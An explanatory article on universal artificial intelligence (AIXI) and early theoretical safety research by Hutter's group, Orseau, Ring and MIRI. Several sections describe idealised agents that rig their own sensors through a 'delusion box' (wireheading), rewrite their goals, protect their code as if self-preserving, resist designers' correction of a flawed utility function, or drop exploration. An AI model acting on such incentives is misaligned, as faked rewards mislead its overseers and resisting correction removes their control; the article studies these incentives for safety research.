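# Universal artificial intelligence theory and DeepMind's early technical safety team

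## Reinforcement learning and universal artificial intelligence

DeepMind's technical AGI safety team has worked, under various names since the mid-2010s, on keeping very capable AI systems under human control and in line with human intentions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can solve a wide range of problems rather than one kind. Several of the team's first researchers had trained in universal artificial intelligence, the theory of agents that learn and act well in every computable environment, which Marcus Hutter developed in Switzerland and then at the Australian National University. This training matters because both the theory and the team's early papers deal with the incentives of reward-maximising agents.

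### Agents, rewards and values

Universal artificial intelligence is a branch of reinforcement learning (RL), the practice of training or designing an agent to choose actions that maximise the total reward it receives over time. At each step the agent sends an action to its environment, which sends back an observation and a numerical reward. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this loop with a guessing game. Each round, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and it keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one head" wins half the time and each of the other two guesses wins a quarter of the time. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and a good agent would notice this from the results and switch.

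The rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it has seen so far is its policy. "Always guess one head" is a policy, and so is "guess whichever number has come up most often". To compare policies one needs a single figure for each, and this figure is the policy's value: the expected sum of future rewards, usually discounted. For a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$,

$$V_\mu^\pi = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_i\right)$$

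where $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$, the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\Gamma$ (the sum of all the $\gamma^i$) scales the result. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and for just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. The agent in effect plans about 20 steps ahead.

Which policy is better can depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 per round with one that averages 0.2 over 80 rounds of exploration and then gets 1.0 every round. The first agent is ahead after 100 rounds, with a total of about 90 to the second's 36, but behind after 1,000 rounds, with about 900 to 936.

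Most practical RL assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), an environment in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In an MDP the agent can keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, one for the value of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$, and correct an entry after every step. Two standard algorithms differ in a single term of that correction. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$, arrives in state $s'$ and there takes action $a'$. Sarsa, which as *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes takes its name from those five variables, makes the update

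$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

and Q-learning makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. Sarsa uses the action the agent really took next, random experiments included, so it learns the value of the behaviour actually followed. This is on-policy learning. Q-learning uses the best available next action whether or not the agent took it, so it learns the value of the best behaviour while following some other one, which is off-policy learning. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the condition for this to work: if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks suitably, the Q-learning table converges to the optimal values.

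A common exercise has an agent walk along a cliff edge to a goal. In Packt's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control*, each step earns a reward of −1 and stepping off the cliff earns −100. Suppose the best move from a square on the edge is worth −5, and random exploration takes the agent over the edge from there one time in twenty. The Q-learning target for a step onto that square is −1 − 5 = −6, while the Sarsa target averages −1 + (0.95 × −5) + (0.05 × −100) = −10.75. Sarsa therefore tends to learn a path further from the drop, while Q-learning learns the short path along the edge, even though the agent keeps falling off as it explores. DeepMind's 2016 work on interrupting agents safely depended on this difference.

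### Building AIXI

An agent in the real world isn't told its exact current state, and events from long ago may still matter. Hutter's theory drops the Markov assumption and allows any environment a computer could simulate. The agent can use its whole history of actions and percepts (observations with their rewards) as evidence. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) defines this agent, called AIXI, by combining decision theory, which gives the best action when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which supplies the probabilities when they are unknown.

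AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs. Each program $q$ runs on a fixed universal Turing machine $U$ (an idealised computer that can run any program), reads the agent's actions and prints the percepts that would follow. One program might simulate the coin game and another a chess opponent. Random environments need no separate treatment, because each is a mixture of deterministic ones.

Each program then gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The reason for this number is easiest to see by imagining someone who writes programs by tossing a coin for every bit. A given 3-bit program turns up with probability 1/8, a given 5-bit program with probability 1/32. Solomonoff's prior assigns to any string of data $x$ the probability that a random program prints something beginning with $x$:

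$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Data with a short explanation therefore start out more probable, which is a version of Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter give the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 as an example. Nearly everyone continues it with 10, but the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. The prior gives more weight to the rule "twice $k$" because it takes fewer bits to write down.

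The agent learns by Bayesian updating. When the programs are deterministic, it rules out every program whose output differs from what it saw, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

Finally AIXI plans. For every sequence of actions it might take and every sequence of percepts that might come back, it adds up the rewards, weights them by the surviving programs, and takes the action that begins the best plan. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, put the whole agent in one line, for a lifetime of $m$ rounds and with $k$ as the current round:

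$$a_k = \arg\max_{a}\,\sum_{e_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\,\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\,\max_{a_m}\,\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\sum_{q\,:\,q\text{ fits }(a_{1:m},\,e_{1:m})}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $e_i$ is the percept of round $i$, which includes the reward $r_i$. A program $q$ "fits" if, given the actions $a_{1:m}$ of all $m$ rounds, it prints exactly the percepts $e_{1:m}$. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that fit a given history, past and imagined. The bracket is the reward still to come in that history. The alternating maxima and sums resemble a chess player's search through moves and replies, except that the formula averages over percepts instead of assuming an opponent's best replies.

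A toy case with only two programs shows the parts working together. (The real AIXI has infinitely many.)

| Environment | Length | Weight | Normalised weight | Reward for action x | Reward for action y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

If one round remains, action x has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and action y has 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48. The agent picks x, even though A is four times as probable as B and y is better in A. If an observation then rules out B, A has probability 1, so the expected rewards become 0.5 for x and 0.6 for y, and the agent picks y.

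With two rounds left, the agent's plan also includes what it will learn. Each action gives different rewards in the two environments, so the first reward reveals which environment the agent is in, and it can then choose the better action. Starting with x gives an expected total reward of 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.6) + 0.2 × (1 + 1) = 1.28, and starting with y gives 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.6) + 0.2 × (0 + 1) = 1.16. Choosing x twice whatever the first reward would give only 1.2. The formula has no separate rule for exploration. The agent explores exactly as much as its weights make worthwhile, which turns out to be a weakness.

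No computer can run AIXI. Completing the last sum requires knowing which programs fit the history, and no general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far is slow or stuck forever. Hutter called this the theory's major drawback in his 2000 abstract. In 2012 he described AIXI as "limit-computable", meaning that a program could print guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settle on the right one, though nothing would signal that they had settled. But Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI with an infinite horizon, on its usual definition, is not even limit-computable. One obstacle is that a program cannot in general establish that two actions are exactly equal in value, and another is that the usual definition of value conditions on the environment never ending. They also showed that an agent avoids both obstacles and is limit-computable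 if it chooses an action within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best and its value function works one step at a time.

Cruder approximations can run on a computer, and Hutter reports that one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pacman by trial and error, without any knowledge of the rules. But the theory has influenced later safety work more through the ideal agent, which researchers can prove results about.

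### Intelligence as a weighted score

Legg and Hutter turned the same machinery into a definition. Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally, the universal intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Because the totals are capped, this version of value needs no discounting. If the toy environments A and B were the only two and lasted one round, "pick x" would score 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 1 = 0.094 and "pick y" would score 0.075. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, since it maximises this very sum.

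The measure ranks simple agents in a sensible order. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it excels in only one fairly complex environment, which has a tiny weight, and earns little reward in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation, and experiments one time in ten, scores higher. It scores higher still if the table also covers the previous step. Like AIXI, the measure is not computable. Legg, by then affiliated with DeepMind, and Veness looked for a practical test based on it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

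Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight partly because infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, and partly because people generally regard preferring the simplest explanation as rational. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force. The need for unequal weights does not show that they should be based on program length, which also depends on the programming language.

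### The choice of machine

For prediction alone, the choice of universal machine hardly matters. Any universal machine can run programs written for any other through a translator, so changing machines alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most the translator's length, and the number of prediction errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no similar result exists for AIXI, though most people in the field had hoped for one.

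Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior". It takes any computable policy, however bad, and adds a hypothesis called Hell, under which the world behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Hell has a prior weight of ½, and the ordinary mixture of all environments has a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these normalise to about 0.91 and 0.09. While the agent follows the policy, Hell and the ordinary mixture predict the same percepts, so no evidence ever shifts the weights. Deviating is worth nothing under Hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most about 0.09. If the agent expects more than 0.1 from following the policy, it does so. It is a perfect Bayesian reasoner throughout, but it never makes the deviation that would show Hell to be false.

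Leike and Hutter describe a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A dogmatic AIXI can stick to a policy that predicts only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. On the Legg-Hutter intelligence measure, an AIXI built on one universal Turing machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score is computed on another. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a cut-down, computable version of AIXI, from acting at all.

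Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but they could not say what a natural one is. One could require short translators to and from a reference machine, but the choice of reference would then need justifying. The requirement may not even exclude the unnatural machines, since by Leike and Hutter's bound, a translator for running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ needs only 4 extra bits.

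Hutter had proved AIXI Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This older guarantee is also weak, because Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival, one can build a "buddy" environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival, so no rival does at least as well everywhere.

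A more demanding standard is asymptotic optimality. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the value of its policy approaches the value of the best policy over time. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets a weak form of this standard, which only requires the gap between the two values to vanish on average. Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved that, for computable discounting, no policy meets the strong form in every deterministic computable environment.

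Their proof uses a world with two actions, "up", which gives a reward of ½, and "down", which gives none. An agent that becomes optimal there must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second world looks identical until the agent plays "down" for long enough, after which every further "down" gives a reward of 1. Because the agent has stopped making long runs of "down", it never finds out which world it is in.

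Random exploration avoids this problem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent with a bounded planning horizon that explores at random, less and less often, and is strongly asymptotically optimal with probability one. Such an agent may not be desirable. According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), if no "heaven" of maximal reward is within reach, even a weakly optimal agent must keep trying every computable policy, for any given length of time, in every kind of situation that regularly recurs. Some of those policies will be ruinous. Lattimore and Hutter noticed that the definition of asymptotic optimality does not penalise ruin, because once an agent is in an inescapable trap, no policy can do better than its own, so it counts as optimal.

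### An agent outside its world

The remaining limit is AIXI's separation from its environment. In the one-line formula, the two exchange only actions and percepts. AIXI therefore can't consider any hypothesis in which an event in the world changes how it picks its next action. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and describes them as existing outside their environment, needing to be larger than it, and being made of different stuff from what they reason about. A real machine is a small part of its world, and something in that world can damage it, reprogram it or switch it off. Much of the early safety work by people from this field began by asking what happens to a universal agent when the separation is slightly relaxed, for instance by letting the agent alter its own code.

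An obvious repair is to have the agent treat its own actions as more data for the same programs to explain. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) analyses this variant under the name "joint AIXI". Researchers had usually assumed without proof that it fails, and the analysis yields both positive and negative results. The agent's choices come from a process outside its own class of hypotheses, so guarantees that require the class to contain the truth no longer apply.

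The same gap appears when a world contains a second AIXI. A program can compute each of AIXI's hypotheses or approximate it from below. Neither is possible for AIXI itself, so AIXI gives no weight to the true description of a world containing another AIXI. This is called the grain-of-truth problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews a remedy from 2015 and 2016, the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will output, even when those programs use the same device. Agents with a reflective oracle can include each other among their hypotheses, which solves the problem of other agents. But an agent that models others, or even predicts its own actions, may still not be part of the world it models. Self-AIXI, a later variant that predicts its own actions, has this limitation.

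## What universal-agent theory said about delusion, self-modification and death, 2011–2016

AIXI is an uncomputable agent that plans to maximize expected reward and is defined as separate from the world. Between 2011 and 2016, a small group of researchers, several of whom later joined DeepMind, relaxed that separation. They studied similar agents that could alter their own senses, then their own code, and asked what a perfect planner would do with these powers. They worked almost entirely from definitions and proofs, without trained systems to observe.

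### The delusion box

Designers of learning machines already knew that a badly chosen reward can have a shortcut. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring of the IDSIA institute in Switzerland and Laurent Orseau of AgroParisTech in Paris mention a robot that learns to turn in circles because it is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. They studied the most general shortcut they could think of, an agent's control over its own observations.

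Their "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's sensors. Each action combines an ordinary action for the world with a small program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent sees only the result. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other, such as one that always outputs a reward of 1.

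Ring and Orseau gave this box to four agents. All four plan as AIXI does, but they differ in what they maximise and how they weight the future.

The reward-seeking agent uses the box. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to being in a world with a delusion box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects there if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if every world without a box pays the full reward of 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

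$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.67, and if it yields 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. The more reward an agent gets from honest work, the surer it has to be that the box exists, but some degree of confidence is enough as long as that reward is below the maximum.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that utility. If it needs ten steps to reach the goal and three to fake the observations, faking them avoids seven halvings, so the agent uses the box even if it assigns a probability of only just over 1/128 to the box existing. The prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility for predicting its next observation correctly, programs the box to print something monotonous.

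Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently. It aims to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible. It already knows what its own program will make the box print, so the output rules out very few of them, and Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of this agent will not use the box consistently. Orseau later explained the difference in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He said that an agent can easily fake a reward but can't fake new knowledge, because it already knows any information it would plant.

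Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best kind for an artificial general intelligence. That seems too quick, because their argument shows that this agent pursues its own aim honestly, but people may not want a powerful machine that aims only to find things out. Orseau also told Muehlhauser about a technical defect in the 2011 version. It was built for deterministic worlds and could mistake noise for information, so it might stare at a detuned television forever. At the time, he was finishing a paper with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter on a version for random environments that lacked this defect.

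The analysis assumes that the agent has already explored enough to believe in the box. This is a restriction, because Orseau had shown that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Ring and Orseau also call their results "statements" backed by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can.

### Code that can change

In a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the agent rewrite its own code, which the environment could read but not change. They tested their agents with an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the offer is a larger reward than the agent could get any other way, if it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action.

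Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.6 a round for ten rounds and the gambit gives 1 a round. The agent compares total rewards of 6 and 10 and accepts the gambit, because it values its intelligence only as a means to reward. If the offer is false, the agent gets nothing and can no longer do anything about it. It would still accept whenever it thought the offer was more than 60% likely to be genuine. Orseau and Ring called such agents mortal because they can destroy their own ability to pursue their goals.

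*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* also lets the environment write to the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent either keeps its code or becomes a simpleton that makes the box print 0. With its code intact, it can give itself a reward of 1 in every round. It therefore gets reward exactly when its code survives, so the optimal reward-seeking agent acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code, even though nobody gave it that aim. Such an agent could also be good at surviving, because it needs to overwrite only the reward and can keep checking its other observations for signs of danger. The prediction-seeking agent has to overwrite the observations themselves, so it can no longer use them to detect danger.

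Ring and Orseau argue this equivalence only for the special case and for an agent that knows its environment, though they expect the same eventual result for learning agents. They also keep part of the old separation, since an infinitely fast device outside the world still runs the agent's code. *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this too by having the environment perform all of the agent's computations. Designing an agent then means finding which initial bits in a block of memory lead to the best expected future. Some people objected that nobody could use such a framework in practice, and Orseau replied in the Muehlhauser interview that they should blame the real world for that.

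Hutter's group at the Australian National University (ANU) returned to self-modification five years later and proved theorems about it. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions share it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found that whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it calculates value.

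Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility function, the rule by which it scores histories, returns the reward it gets for playing. A bug in the interface accepts a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1. Should the agent send the command? Everitt and colleagues define three value functions that answer differently. Writing $u_t$ for the current utility function, $u_{t+1}$ for the one chosen for the next step, $\pi$ for the policy under evaluation and $\pi_{t+1}$ for the policy the agent will really have after the modification,

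$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q^{\text{he}} = \mathbf{E}\,[\,u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\text{he},\,\pi}\,]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q^{\text{ig}} = \mathbf{E}\,[\,u_{t} + \gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\,\pi}\,]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & Q^{\text{re}} = \mathbf{E}\,[\,u_{t} + \gamma V_t^{\text{re},\,\pi_{t+1}}\,]
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose careful play earns 0.6 a round, careless play earns 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the total discounted value of a constant reward is ten times the reward per round. In the model, the agent makes a move and modifies itself in the same step, so its first move is still careful. After that, every move scores 1 under the new function, so the modified agent has no reason to play well.

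| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects future moves from | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new utility function | The current policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current utility function | The current policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The current utility function | The modified policy | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent sends the command. The ignorant agent doesn't see that the command will change how it plays, so it is indifferent to sending it and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that its future self would play worse chess, judges that outcome by its current goal, and doesn't send the command.

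Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent's first policy maximises the realistic value function, every later policy it rewrites itself into will act equally well by the original utility function. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, which is more useful because an agent indifferent between several might pick a bad one. It also allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the agent's code faster.

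The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do and that the original utility function is what its designers want. If the function is wrong, the agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. Everitt and colleagues note this problem and add that a realistic agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove its random exploration, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. The theorem also doesn't cover wireheading, in which an agent keeps its goal but rigs the chess program to report wins. Everitt and Hutter treated that problem separately.

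### Death as missing probability

Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print percepts for a while and then stop. Under such a hypothesis, the probabilities of all possible next percepts may add up to less than 1, for example 0.95. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure. AIXI cannot leave these hypotheses out, because there is no general method for determining which programs will stop.

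Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.05 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning that it will receive no more percepts and take no more actions. For a hypothesis $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, the probability of death is

$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e}\nu(e \mid h,a)$$

They prove that a value-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. The 0 follows from the value formula, which has no more rewards to add once the percepts stop, and not from anyone's choice.

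Whether the agent seeks or avoids death therefore depends on whether its other rewards are above or below 0. For example, an agent that knows its environment might have to choose between living for ten rounds at a reward of 0.5 per round and jumping off a cliff. Living is worth 5 and jumping is worth 0, so the agent doesn't jump. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Living is then worth −5 and jumping is still worth 0, so the agent jumps. If the distribution had no missing probability, this shift would lower the value of every policy equally and wouldn't affect the agent's choice, but here it leaves the value of dying unchanged.

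Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire. Designers could give an agent negative rewards so that, once it was capable enough, it would end its own existence instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. This would spare designers from having to write down a forbidden condition that a clever agent could get around. But they accept that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to self-destruct would be a serious design problem.

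An agent that has to learn about its environment also can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to a safe world and an otherwise identical one with a 10% chance of death in each round. After surviving ten rounds, it gives the dangerous world a weight of about 0.26, and after fifty, about 0.005, even if the dangerous world is the real one. Martin and colleagues prove that in the long run AIXI's estimate of the probability of death goes to zero along the path it actually takes. It may still believe that other paths are deadly. For example, if it never goes near a cliff, it gets no evidence about whether jumping is deadly, so it keeps its initial belief that it is.

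These results are about death only if the missing probability is related to real danger. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports no strong argument that it is. A program may stop printing because it is a defective predictor, in which case the missing probability can represent ignorance and be distributed among the possible futures in any way. This criticism weakens the claim that AIXI has any sensible estimate of its own risk, but it does not affect the mathematics of the reward shift, because AIXI's usual value formula assigns 0 to the missing futures whatever they represent.

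### Learning a goal without faking the evidence

One answer to the delusion box was Hibbard's model-based utility functions, which score the state of the world, as the agent models it, instead of the signal from its sensors. A chess agent of this kind aims for a winning position on the board, so a false report of a win doesn't help it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls this the natural way to avoid wireheading. It concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but adds that an agent without one will first fail in simpler and more serious ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

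The bigger difficulty is writing the utility function, because nobody knows how to do this for a vague goal such as making people happy. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to combine this approach with the convenience of rewards. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function $u^*$. A judge looks at the state $s$ and issues an inner reward $u^*(s)$. The agent sees only an observed reward, which differs from the inner reward if the agent has tampered with its sensors.

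Everitt and Hutter use an example to show that this alone changes nothing. An agent believes there is a two-thirds chance that losing is bad (a utility of −1) and a one-third chance that losing is good (+1). It can either lose or reach a neutral position worth 0 in either case. Its best plan is to lose on purpose and set its sensor to report +1. Only the hypothesis that losing is good explains a reward of +1 after a loss, so by manufacturing evidence for the goal that is easier to satisfy, the agent becomes certain that it has done well.

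Their remedy restricts which actions the agent may consider. The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that it will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, tampering included. $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that $r$ is the true utility of $s$, according to its beliefs $C(u)$ about utility functions. The agent may consider an action only if $B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$ for every reward and every state the action might lead to. In the example, the agent is certain that the rigged sensor will show +1 but assigns only a one-third probability to +1 being the true utility of losing, so it may not rig the sensor. With an honest sensor, losing has an expected utility of ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × (+1) = −⅓, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

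Everitt and Hutter prove that for permitted actions the value reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

in which the observed reward no longer appears. The agent can still learn. Deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, though seeing the milk should, and the constraint applies the same rule to rewards. The designers also never have to list the actions that count as wireheading, which would be very hard if the agent's picture of the world were a neural network that nobody could read.

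They tested this in a toy model with 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four sensor modes (accurate, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at +3). An ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at +3. The constrained agent chose only permitted actions, which left the sensor accurate under most settings of the model.

The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and the paper leaves sequences for later work. It also requires $B$ and $C to agree wherever the sensors are accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest working out $C$ from a few states where the designers know the sensors are accurate, and in the toy model two well-chosen states were enough. It is much less clear whether this would work for a large class of utility functions. The constraint removes the agent's incentive to tamper, but it doesn't prevent accidental tampering or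 tampering by somebody else.

### Other agents, and the agent itself

MIRI's researchers were using logic to study similar questions. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) used a model close to Orseau and Ring's to study agents that change their own code only after finding a suitable proof about the change. Such an agent has to reason about successors as powerful as itself. If its reasoning is too strong, it becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, and if it is too weak, it rejects obviously good ones. The ANU paper on self-modification, in turn, grew out of a MIRIx workshop.

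The two groups' main joint result concerns the grain-of-truth problem, which arises when a world contains a second AIXI. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) starts with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose every available strategy has the form "cooperate until round $t$, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever". The best response to any beliefs about such strategies has the same form, so each player's hypotheses include what the other will really do. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, this is no longer guaranteed, because the best response may lie outside the set. More generally, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than anything it can model.

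*Reflective Oracles* (2015) had introduced a solution to this problem, the reflective oracle. A program can query it about whether some machine will print 1 with a probability above $p$. A machine could query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0 and then print the opposite, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$. In this case it gives each answer with equal probability, so the machine prints 1 exactly half the time.

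Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. They proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approximate it.

Being able to represent the other players doesn't guarantee good play. If the rules of the game are unknown and one mistake can be permanent, a Bayes-optimal agent may avoid the risky actions that would correct its beliefs. Leike and colleagues address this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its weight, acts on it for a while and then picks again. If all the agents do this, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its policy alone. But the extra exploration can hurt performance. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration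 of such agents, Thompson sampling does worse than the Bayes-optimal policy because it sticks with poor plans for too long.

A later paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), uses the same tools to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Self-prediction had turned out to be hard without these tools. Joint AIXI doesn't use them and treats its own actions as more data to explain. Cole Wyeth and Hutter studied the consequences in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

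AIXI's ability to learn rests on a property called domination. A mixture $\nu$ dominates a hypothesis $\mu$ if, for some constant $c>0$,

$$\nu(x) \ge c\,\mu(x)\quad\text{for every history } x$$

If the mixture gives the true hypothesis a weight of 1/1000, it assigns every history at least a thousandth of the probability that the true hypothesis does, so its total prediction error can't grow without limit. Joint AIXI may lack this guarantee, because its hypotheses are all distributions that a program can approximate from below, and its own policy probably isn't of this kind. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, joint AIXI fails to learn some sequences chosen by an adversary. Wyeth and Hutter meant joint AIXI as an illustration of what goes wrong, not as a design to build. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) looks to reflective oracles for a fix.

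### From ideal agents to trained networks

No one can build the agents in these theorems, so the results may not hold for a neural network that has learned from examples and rewards. Ring and Orseau argued in a footnote that only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and that this guarantee helps in working out the limits of computable agents. Everitt and colleagues treated perfect rationality as a limit that increasingly intelligent systems may approach, which lets researchers study the systems' incentives without knowing how they work inside. Martin and colleagues were more cautious, writing that it would be naive to expect every agent to conform to their sketch and that computable agents may behave differently.

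The reply is reasonable for results about incentives. If the best policy in a set-up is to seize the reward signal, then a system that gets better at maximising reward there has more to gain from seizing it. But we can't tell from the argument how capable a system must be before this matters. The argument also assumes that the system plans for reward. Q-learning, for instance, only estimates how much reward each action brings in each state, so it can't learn what a delusion box does until it happens to use one. A network trained with rewards may have learned habits that earned reward in training without having reward as its aim.

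AIXI's behavior depends on the universal machine used to define it. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy, in which case it may never use the delusion box. Ring and Orseau avoid this problem by assuming that the agent already believes the box exists.

The reassuring theorems are harder to apply to trained agents than the warnings are. A realistic agent keeps its goal because it maximises a particular value function exactly and knows the effect of every modification. Training guarantees neither condition, and the theorem doesn't cover agents that only come close to meeting them.

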